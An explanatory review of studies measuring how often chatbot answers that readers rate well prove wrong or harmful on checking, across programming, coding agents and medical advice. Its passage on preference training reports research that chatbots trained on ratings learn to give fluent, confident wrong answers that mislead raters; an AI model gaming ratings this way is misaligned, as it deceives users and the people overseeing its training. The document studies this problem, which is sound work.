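# How often well-rated chatbot answers turn out to be wrong or harmful

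## What a rating and a later check each measure

A person who asks a chatbot a question usually judges the answer while reading it. Whether the answer was right may become clear only later, when an expert checks it or somebody acts on it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have tried to measure how often readers' judgements disagree with later checks in programming, medicine, law and several other fields. Their results vary widely, partly because the studies count different things.

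A refund dispute in Canada is a simple case of the disagreement. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The reply was polite and specific. It said people who had already travelled could still submit their ticket for the reduced rate, and should "kindly do so within 90 days". Moffatt paid full fare for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the week, and eventually learned from airline staff that Air Canada did not allow retroactive claims. The correct rule was on another page of the same website, which the chatbot's reply linked to. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

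Moffatt would presumably have given the reply a good rating if the website had asked for one that first day, because it was clear and answered the question. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. But a reader of a fluent wrong answer is in much the same position whatever software produced it.

### Three error rates and their denominators

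A *reading-time rating* is a judgement someone makes of an answer when they read it, such as a score out of five, a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up, or a statement that the advice seems valid. *Checked correctness* is whether the answer meets an outside standard, such as a clinical guideline, a statute, tests that run the code, or the judgement of an expert panel.

A study that has both a rating and a later check for the same answers can report at least three error rates. The *base error rate* is the share of all answers that are wrong. The *overlooked-error rate* is the share of wrong answers that readers accept as right. *Wrong among well-rated* is the share of well-rated answers that turn out to be wrong when checked. This last rate is the one that matters to a person who has just read an answer and liked it.

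All three appear in one paper. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, which is a base error rate. Twelve programmers then judged some of the answers and failed to spot 39% of the wrong ones, which is an overlooked-error rate. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of cases, which is a rating and does not by itself measure error. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. A headline could quote any of these four figures correctly and still misdescribe what it counts. The paper's abstract makes this easy because it reports a preference for ChatGPT "35% of the time" and overlooked misinformation "39% of the time",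 although the first is a share of all the comparisons and the second a share of the wrong answers only.

The term "false positive rate" also means different things in different papers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, define it as how often people consider an answer correct when it is wrong, which is the overlooked-error rate. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses it for the share of a model's worked mathematics solutions with a correct final answer whose reasoning is faulty or incomplete. That rate was 8% on average and 30% on the hardest problems. Because it counts only solutions that passed a check, it resembles the share of well-rated answers that are wrong. The 8% can't be compared directly with a false positive rate from Wen and colleagues, since the two are different fractions.

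### How the three rates fit together

Readers' approval works as a filter. Some wrong answers get through it and so do most right ones, and the useful question is how many of the answers that got through are wrong. Write *e* for the base error rate, *w* for the share of wrong answers that readers rate well, and *r* for the share of right answers that readers rate well. If "rated well" means "accepted as right", *w* is the overlooked-error rate. Out of all answers, a share e·w is both wrong and well-rated, and a share (1 − e)·r is both right and well-rated. Therefore

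wrong among well-rated = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

An invented set of 1,000 answers illustrates Bayes' rule. In this set, 20% of the answers are wrong, and readers approve 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Readers approve | Readers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| All answers | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 approved answers, 160 (18%) are wrong. An answer picked at random would have a 20% chance of being wrong, so the ratings barely reduced the risk. The readers rejected 40 wrong answers, but they also rejected 80 right ones. If they had been more careful and approved only 40% of the wrong answers and the same number of right ones, 80 of the 800 approved answers would be wrong, or 10%, and approval would have halved the risk.

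Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by w/r, where w and r are the rates at which readers approve wrong and right answers. In the first case, those odds start at 1 to 4 and w/r is 8/9, so approval barely changes them. If readers approve wrong answers as often as right ones, w/r is one and their approval carries no information about whether an answer is right, however strict they are overall.

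The chatbot's base error rate matters just as much. If the more careful readers use a weaker chatbot that gets half its answers wrong, 31% of the answers they approve will be wrong. If the less careful readers use a chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong, under 2% of the answers they approve will be wrong, although they still miss four errors in every five. Both "readers accept 80% of wrong answers" and "98% of approved answers are right" would accurately describe this second case.

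In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, to answer 150 medical questions from an online health platform. Based on grades from four physicians, 44% of the answers were placed in a low-accuracy group. Lay readers then judged a sample and called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones. If those rates held for all the answers, 42% of the answers that lay readers called valid would be low-accuracy, compared with 44% of all answers.

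The 42% is a rough figure calculated from their results. The low-accuracy group includes answers that the physicians mostly marked "maybe", so it is broader than "wrong". The lay readers also saw an artificial mix, because the researchers chose 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by doctors. This is a sensible way to measure *w* and *r*, but it fixes the share of bad answers in advance, so *e* has to come from elsewhere, here from the physicians' grades for all 150. Using the artificial mix to estimate *e* would give 48% instead of 42%.

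### Four kinds of study

Researchers have used four designs to study the gap between ratings and later checks, but only two measure it directly. In one, readers rate answers and experts check the same answers. In the other, researchers compare people's ratings with what happened after they used the answer.

Shekar and colleagues used the design with shared answers, as did Wen and colleagues, who gave programmers up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, let them run it, and paid them more for getting it right. Studies like these yield *w* and *r*, and also *e* if the researchers sample the answers without arranging the mix. Their main weakness is that the situation is staged. Shekar's readers had to imagine being the patient who had asked. Somebody with no symptoms may read less carefully than a worried person, or may be calmer and notice more, and we can't tell which from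 the study. The result also depends on how long the readers have and whether they may look things up.

In an *audit*, experts put set questions to chatbots and grade the answers, usually without involving ordinary readers. Kabir and colleagues did this in part of their study, coding 517 ChatGPT answers for errors. The result is a base error rate for that model, those questions and that grading rule. If half the answers are wrong, readers might still catch every error or none of them, so an audit alone can't show how large the gap is between readers' ratings and the experts' grades.

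Some organisations audit chatbot answers and also survey general trust, but the two results together don't measure the gap. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI search tools in September 2025. Google's AI Overviews responded to only 28 of them, which left 228 answers for Which? experts to mark. Which? also surveyed 4,189 adults, and around half of those who use AI said they trust its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. The survey asked about trust in general, so its figure can't stand in for *w* or show that half of users would believe the faulty answers. A person can trust ChatGPT to a reasonable extent and still doubt its answers about broadband contracts.

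Which? rated each answer separately for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into overall scores. A *composite score* like this is reasonable for a buying guide but a poor measure of error, because a clear and useful answer with a mistake in it can outscore a correct but muddled one, and a tool's score cannot be converted into a share of wrong answers. Each subject area also included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. How fair that is depends on how often real users ask such questions.

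The study design closest to what happened to Moffatt follows people after they read the chatbot's answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 online participants shop in a simulated store. Participants saw a list of products with the features hidden and got a requirement, such as an 8K screen. They questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot's service out of five. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Half had used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half had used one trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes. The first ratings averaged 3.74 and 3.69 respectively, which gave no reason to choose between the two. In the second ratings, the average for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other chatbot's was 3.71. The regret rate for the chatbot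 trained on immediate ratings, which the researchers took from buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, was 64%.

The second score is a *hindsight rating*, which a person gives after seeing what followed from the answer. It is still a rating, and good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. In this experiment, people who bought nothing also learned nothing new before they rated again. Liang and colleagues therefore also computed a utility for each decision. A product that missed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1. The first chatbot's users averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing. The purchases were simulated, so the experiment shows that ratings can fall sharply once people see outcomes, but not how often that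 happens to real customers.

### Wrong answers and harmful ones

An answer can also be incorrect without being harmful. Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any statement in it contained a factual, conceptual, code or terminological error, and they note that some incorrect answers were mostly wrong while others were wrong in a few lines. The 52% counted as incorrect therefore includes answers that misuse a term in an otherwise sound explanation as well as answers whose code fails, even though a programmer who relies on that explanation may not be harmed.

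Harm can also come from what an answer leaves out. The Which? testers asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", although the allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings or investment account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full sum, which could have put a saver in breach of the tax rules. The investment suggestions might have been sound if the account had no limit, but the saver needed a sentence about the limit. On a question about slow broadband, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews all missed that the relevant code of practice is voluntary for providers. Meta AI and AI Overviews also claimed that customers could leave any contract without penalty, which is true only of providers that have signed up. An expert who grades sentence by sentence might pass most of an answer with an omission like these.

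How much damage an error does depends on how many people act on it, which an accuracy grade doesn't measure. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), thousands of tourists travelled to Jurilovca after ChatGPT and other systems wrongly confirmed that a local festival would take place. An audit would have counted the error as one wrong answer about an event listing. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, so the details deserve some caution.

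### Why one person's rating affects other people

Ratings affect more people than those who give them, because developers use them to train chatbots. The best-known form of this *preference training* is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first judge a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues point out that correctness, a hurried person's opinion of correctness, and the reward model's imitation of that opinion are three separate quantities, and that developers optimise the chatbot for the last of these. The reward model inherits the weaknesses of the raters, who overlook subtle errors and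 tend to approve assertive or long-winded answers. As Liang and colleagues stress, raters also mostly judge on the spot, before the results of the advice are known. Whether this training causes the gap between ratings and later checks, or the models simply don't know better, is a separate question from how wide the gap is. In both cases, a vote for a fluent wrong answer can end up in the training data and push the chatbot towards giving more answers like it.

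## Programming answers: ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT six days after the chatbot's release, according to *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023). Programmers go to the site to read and judge answers, and they often paste the code into their own work. A wrong answer that reads well is a nuisance there, because some faults don't show until the code runs or someone attacks it. Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of the ChatGPT programming answers they studied. This is the most quoted figure on the subject, and it is reasonable for what they measured, but that is narrower than many people who quote it suppose.

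### How the 52% came about

The researchers wanted a balanced set of questions rather than a typical one. From a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow's archive, they took questions from the top tenth, the middle and the bottom tenth by views. They divided each group into questions posted before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and again into conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. Then they drew equal numbers at random from each category and discarded any that their software had sorted into the wrong type, which left 517.

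Kabir and colleagues gave each question's title, text and tags to a new session of the free ChatGPT, which ran on the model GPT-3.5, and kept the first reply. Someone with a real problem would often write back to say that the code didn't work. The study left out such follow-ups because designing them for every question would have taken too much work, so we can't tell from its data how many of the errors a follow-up would have fixed.

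Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence. When they first labelled 20 answers independently, they agreed rather poorly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.45 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They discussed the conflicts, merged overlapping labels and eventually reached 0.83. One version of the paper mistakenly lists 248 correct and 259 incorrect answers, ten short of 517. A count of 269 incorrect answers would fit both the total and the 52%.

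Conceptual errors were the most common kind. They appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers and usually meant that ChatGPT had misread the question. One person asked how to use public and private access modifiers and got an account of the benefits of encapsulation in C++. Factual errors, such as a made-up link or a function that doesn't do what the answer claims, appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers, faulty code in 28% and misused terms in 12%. Some answers had more than one kind of error. Of the errors in the code, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong or non-existent functions and libraries, and only 2% were syntax errors. A programmer normally finds a syntax error as soon as they run the code, but code with wrong logic can run without complaint and give the wrong result.

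The error rate also depended on the question.

| Questions | ChatGPT answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Top tenth by views | 45% |
| Middle of the ranking | 54% |
| Bottom tenth by views | 58% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 58% |

Both patterns were statistically significant, but the differences between conceptual, how-to and debugging questions (52% to 55%) were not. Kabir and colleagues think that ChatGPT did better where its training data held more about the topic. That seems likely, and it means that the 52% depends on the mix of questions they chose. Weighting the questions by views would have given a figure nearer 45%. Someone who turns to a chatbot because a web search found nothing probably has a question more like those in the bottom rows of the table.

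The 52% error rate was measured on a 2023 model, so it is not an estimate for the models programmers use in 2026. The researchers also tried GPT-4, then new and available only to paying users, on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 had fixed the same share of all GPT-3.5's errors and made no new ones, its error rate would have been about 37%. But the test couldn't reveal new errors, because it included only questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

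### Twelve programmers and 56 pairs of answers

For the reading test, the researchers picked eight of the questions, five with a wrong ChatGPT answer and three with a right one. The twelve participants were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one working software engineer. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer, in random order and identical formatting. They scored each answer out of five for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness, said which they preferred, guessed which came from a machine, and marked which one, if either, was incorrect. They could use search engines and documentation, but not Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Everyone used the full 20 minutes, and together they rated 56 pairs, spending a little over four minutes on each.

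Participants generally chose sensibly, preferring the human answer 65% of the time. They rated it more correct (4.41 against 3.21), more useful (4.21 against 3.42) and more concise (4.16 against 3.69), but rated the two about equally comprehensive. Some of this preference may come from wariness of machines, since participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time.

When the researchers asked why participants had missed 39% of the wrong answers, seven of the twelve said the logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them, six blamed their own lack of expertise, and two mentioned how human the answers sounded. Of the six who gave language style as a reason for their preferences, four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured manner and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "it feels like it's trying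 to teach me something". Kabir and colleagues noticed that participants caught obvious errors but tended to miss or play down those they could confirm only with documentation or a programming environment. Two of the twelve, however, marked an answer with an obvious error as correct and preferred it.

A separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers fits what the participants said. ChatGPT's answers used more words associated with analysis and confidence than human answers did, and fewer associated with hesitation or negative emotion. They also conveyed less about the risks of a solution, which could matter to a reader deciding whether to check it.

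Participants had rated their familiarity with each question's topic beforehand, and the researchers found no significant relation between these ratings and missing an error, although six participants blamed their lack of expertise. Familiarity may offer little protection against a well-written answer, or people may judge their own familiarity poorly. But with so few pairs, the test could have detected only a strong relation, so it is weak evidence that experts would do no better.

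### Testing the 77%

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. But the researchers had arranged for ChatGPT to be wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 62.5% of the preferred answers would have been wrong even if participants had paid no attention to correctness. The relevant result is the difference between the two figures, about 14.5 percentage points.

Twelve people are too few to establish a difference between 77.27% and 62.5%. The published 77.27% matches 17 out of 22. If the true rate were 62.5%, 22 independent choices would include 17 or more wrong answers about one time in nine. The choices weren't independent either, because the same few people judged the same few questions. Everyone also saw the questions in the same order and could skip unfamiliar ones, so wrong answers may not have appeared in 62.5% of the pairs they reached before time ran out.

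The published percentages don't fit a single set of counts. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 34.82% of cases, which is 19.5 of 56 pairs, but the figure of 17 out of 22 implies 22 such preferences. The overlooked-error rate of 39.34% requires a sample of at least 61 answers (24 out of 61), but there were only 56 pairs. Some of the figures may be averages of averages or come from different subsets. The decimal places therefore mean very little, though the broad results may well hold up in a recount.

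Even if the 77% were exact, it would apply only to this mix of questions. With the same preferences across the full set of 517 answers, about 69% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would be wrong. For a chatbot that errs one time in ten, the figure would be about 18%.

The test shows only that a small group, mostly students, missed roughly two in five wrong answers when they had a few minutes and a search engine. Popular accounts went further. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's Odds of Getting Code Questions Correct* quoted The Register, a technology news site, as saying that the bot was "convincing enough to fool a third of participants". The OECD's *Purdue Study*, another AI-written summary, says about one-third of developers trusted the responses. Both report a share of choices as a share of people. The OECD summary also gives 54% as the rate at which ChatGPT misread the context, but that is a share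 of the wrong answers, or about 28% of all answers. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* quotes the researchers as saying that people preferred ChatGPT's answers 39.34% of the time, but in the published paper that figure is the rate of overlooked errors. Novak (2024), in the business outlet Quartz, wrote that ChatGPT answers programming questions "incorrectly 52% of the time". This is more accurate, but it doesn't distinguish answers that contain one wrong statement from answers that fail.

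### Other tests of the same generation of ChatGPT

Kabir and colleagues didn't publish an error rate for the accepted human answers. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* reports factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones. Its researchers also judged that ChatGPT fully addressed 52% of the questions, against 84% for humans. That 52% counts successes and only coincidentally matches the 52% error rate from Kabir and colleagues. The 27% is much lower than that error rate, but it covers only factual errors. Kabir and colleagues found factual errors in about 19% of all answers, so the two studies differ less than their headline figures do.

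*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) reports that its researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer for 97 of 130 Stack Overflow questions. In the same study, 30 developers preferred ChatGPT in 203 of 300 ratings, or 68%, compared with 35% in Kabir and colleagues' test. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The 2023 researchers considered none of the answers, human or machine, fundamentally wrong, so readers were choosing mostly on completeness and clarity, where ChatGPT is strong. Kabir and colleagues' test was designed so that most of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. A preference figure for a chatbot means little unless we know how many of the answers were wrong.

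*Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) compared the code written by a group using ChatGPT and a group using Stack Overflow, rather than people's opinions. The ChatGPT group's code scored higher on algorithm tasks (38.7 against 5.0) and on tasks with unfamiliar libraries (56.2 against 27.4), but lower on debugging (65.9 against 84.2). So a tool that is often wrong can still leave people better off than the alternative, and counting its wrong answers wouldn't show this.

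### Confidence against measured security

Code can pass all its author's tests and still be insecure. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared how secure programmers believed their code was with how secure it actually was. The researchers gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, a code-writing model that predates ChatGPT, and 14 to work without it. Both groups could search the web. Two raters graded every solution. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks as too vague and analysed the other five.

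| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number out as text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks, and the researchers call the last one inconclusive. The percentages come from small numbers, since 3% is one person out of 33 and 21% of the control group is three out of 14. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for security training, programming experience and student status, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The abstract's phrase "significantly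 less secure" is based on separate tests of single tasks, some of which were significant.

On every task, participants with the assistant believed on average that their solutions were more secure than participants without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, assistant users rated its security at 3.5 on average, and the others rated theirs at 2.0. On the directory task, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code at 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those with secure solutions. This doesn't show that trust caused the insecure code, because careful participants may have trusted the assistant less after finding its mistakes.

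In one session, a participant asked for a function to sign a message, repaired a missing import, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted code that was correct but insecure. Another participant, unsure about a requirement for the encryption key, said "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Of the secure solutions, 87% required significant edits to the assistant's output.

Other work from the period found smaller effects. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues on C code, in which people with AI suggestions introduced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. It also cites a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to a still considerable 27.25%. The Codex experiment is good evidence that using an assistant can make people more confident without making their code more secure. It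 is much weaker evidence of the effect's size at the time, and it doesn't show the size with current tools.

### What happens to agents' code after people accept it

By 2025 programmers were also receiving whole changes from coding agents, programs built on language models that edit a project's files themselves. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Merging a change resembles giving an answer a good rating on reading it, but it is more demanding because the maintainers will be responsible for the code afterward and automated tests often run first.

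*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents. Maintainers merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex (the current agent, not the 2022 model), 65% from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code, 54% from Devin and 43% from GitHub's Copilot. They merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes. These are not correctness rates, since agents may get different work in different projects, and a rejection doesn't prove there was an error. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which examines 8,106 attempted fixes, lists failing tests and incomplete repairs among the causes, along with workflow and timing.

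Studies of what happens to code after a merge come closer to a later check, but they contradict one another, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) describe in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Popescu and colleagues found that lines written by humans survive longer than lines from any of the five agents they studied. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines last about as long as human ones but receive more corrective changes. Kraishan found that developers revise code from some agents less often than human code.

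Rahman and colleagues tested how much the method matters by following 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, about half of them by agents, and analysing the same lines in 88 different ways. Their main statistic, a hazard ratio, compares how likely an agent's line and a human's line are to change at any given moment after the merge. A ratio below 1 means the agent's lines last longer. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, the ratio was 0.76 in the researchers' earlier main analysis and stayed below 1 in nearly all the variants. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated each line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects. When they accounted for one commit often altering many lines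 in a project at once, this happened in only three, no more than when the labels were randomly shuffled.

Code survival is a doubtful measure of correctness. A line may go untouched because it works or because nobody uses it, and developers also rewrite good code to add features, so Rahman and colleagues treat a change as neutral. Sorting changes by purpose can also introduce errors. In their earlier study, a loose search for the keyword "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. With these false matches, the apparent share of preventive changes was 29.7% for agents' code and 18.8% for human code, and the measured difference between the two in why developers changed the code roughly doubled.

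Follow-up repairs are a closer measure of errors. According to Rahman and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a verified fix to the same file within 30 days and found the odds 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a human's. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites 3.68% as the share of agents' pull requests with a fix in that period. This figure is hardly comparable with the much higher 52%, which counts any wrong statement in a 2023 chatbot's answers, because it includes only merged changes with a fault that somebody noticed and repaired within a month. The pull requests that Rahman and colleagues followed date from before August 2025, so their results don't cover the agents of 2026.

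The studies also disagree about who maintains code written by agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes, whereas Sawada and colleagues attributed about 83% of the maintenance of agent-created files to human developers. Part of the difference is that the first study counted only fixes and the second counted all later work. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the changes to agents' code by every measure they used, and that nearly all the changes agents made were to code they had written themselves.

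## Medical answers as readers rate them

A programmer can test a chatbot's code by running it, but someone who doubts its medical advice usually has to go by how it reads or ask a professional. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues had professionals judge the answers. They drew 195 questions at random from those posted in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify their credentials. Each question already had a reply from a verified physician. In December the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, each in a new session.

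Licensed health professionals then read each question with both replies, in random order and without giveaway phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". Three of them judged each pair, and they preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 judgements. They rated the information in 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies. They gave 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies one of the top two grades for empathy, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies.

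The evaluators rated "the quality of information provided" on a five-point scale, with no separate score for accuracy. Clinicians would presumably have marked down an error they noticed, but Ayers and colleagues didn't compare the replies with guidelines or count mistakes. They averaged the three scores, a method they describe as suited to subjective outcomes with no ground truth, such as judging figure skating. The 78.6% therefore reflects well-informed readers' judgments as they read the replies, and we can't get an error rate from it. The five evaluators were also coauthors of the paper.

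ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so the evaluators could probably often guess which was which. Two of the published examples suggest what the evaluators rewarded. One person had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician replied with a list of warning signs and scored 4.67 out of 5 for quality, while ChatGPT scored 4.33. All three evaluators still preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33. Another person had swallowed a toothpick. ChatGPT advised contacting a health care provider about any pain, but said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through the digestive system, which a lack of symptoms can't establish. The physician said only that it had probably reached the intestines, and advised going to an emergency room if a stomachache developed. All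 three evaluators again preferred ChatGPT's reply, and they also gave it the higher quality score.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large sample of online participants also rated chatbot replies above physicians' for quality, empathy and trust. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated newer models and physicians' Reddit replies on ten qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro received over 90% favourable ratings on nine qualities and GPT-5 on seven, with recognising uncertainty among GPT-5's weaker areas. The physicians' replies received at least 45% unfavourable ratings on nine of the ten. But short posts by volunteers are a weak comparison, and physicians might write quite differently to their own patients.

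ChatGPT's advantage shrinks when people judge accuracy separately. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. GPT-3.5 scored higher for empathy and readability, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy or relevance. On harder questions from health professionals about drug treatment, evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found wrong facts three to eight times as often in the chatbot's replies as in the physicians'.

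Reviews can miss well-rated answers that are wrong because they treat communication and accuracy as separate subjects. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that readers rated AI replies as more empathetic than physicians' in five of six direct comparisons. The review excluded studies that measured only diagnostic accuracy, which is reasonable for a review of communication, but its result doesn't show whether the more empathetic replies were also correct.

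### Lay readers and answers of known accuracy

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) compared lay readers' judgements with four physicians' grades. The study used 150 questions, divided equally among six areas of medicine, from HealthTap, a telemedicine site where registered physicians answer patients. An earlier preprint of the study describes three experiments with about 100 online participants each.

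In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without being told who had written it. Each answer was a doctor's HealthTap post, a GPT-3 answer the physicians had graded as high-accuracy, or a GPT-3 answer they had graded as low-accuracy.

| Readers' judgement | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
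| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information (out of 5) | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |

Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, and trusted the high-accuracy ones slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.12 for validity and 0.16 for trust). Willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between any of the three groups. Readers significantly preferred the high-accuracy AI answers to the doctors' on the first three measures. The low-accuracy AI answers also scored above the doctors', but those differences could be due to chance.

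Readers rated the doctors' posts lowest, although physicians who didn't know the source gave them an average of 8.24 out of 9 for accuracy. Length might explain the ratings in Ayers and colleagues' study, but here all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Unclear writing may explain the low ratings, since readers said they understood the doctors' posts less well (3.97 out of 5, against about 4.5 for the AI answers). One doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers has several typing errors and is hard to follow. When someone asked if lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader without medical training has little reason to prefer the doctor's answer,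 and GPT-3's is easier to read.

The rough estimate that 42% of the answers readers called valid would be low-accuracy depends on the 95% and 87% rates in the table, which look fairly stable. In a later experiment with 100 other people, readers called 95% to 96% of high-accuracy answers and 86% to 90% of low-accuracy answers valid, depending on the stated author.

### What "low accuracy" covered

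The 42% is alarming only if the low-accuracy answers were wrong, and many may not have been. Each of the four physicians marked every answer "yes" if all its information was accurate, "maybe" if its information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, and "no" if it included inaccurate information. Shekar and colleagues counted these marks as three, two and one points and put answers with a total of nine or less in the low-accuracy group. Three maybes and a yes make nine, so an answer could be in that group even if no physician found anything inaccurate in it.

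Shekar and colleagues say that no high-accuracy answer had a "no", but an answer with three yeses and a no would score ten, which meets the numerical cut-off for that category. The physicians also didn't grade how harmful an answer would be, so the abstract's statement that readers were inclined to follow "potentially harmful medical advice" is an inference from the accuracy grades, and rather a strong one given what a "maybe" could mean.

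The physicians knew they were grading AI answers, and this seems to have affected their grades considerably. Three of them later graded the doctors' posts, again knowing the source. Six other physicians from the same institutions graded a mixture of AI answers and doctors' posts without being told which was which. Three people graded each answer in each round, so the accuracy totals range from 3 to 9.

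| Physicians grading | AI answers, mean accuracy | Doctors' answers, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the source | 7.00 | 8.12 |
| Did not know the source | 8.11 | 8.24 |

The physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy, completeness and strength of claim. Those who didn't know saw no significant difference on any of the three. Shekar and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. The two rounds used different people, so the first group may have been stricter, but then we would expect them to have rated the doctors' posts lower too, and they barely did. Physicians who know a machine wrote an answer may instead look harder and find real faults that others miss. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it had no standard of accuracy besides the physicians' own opinions.

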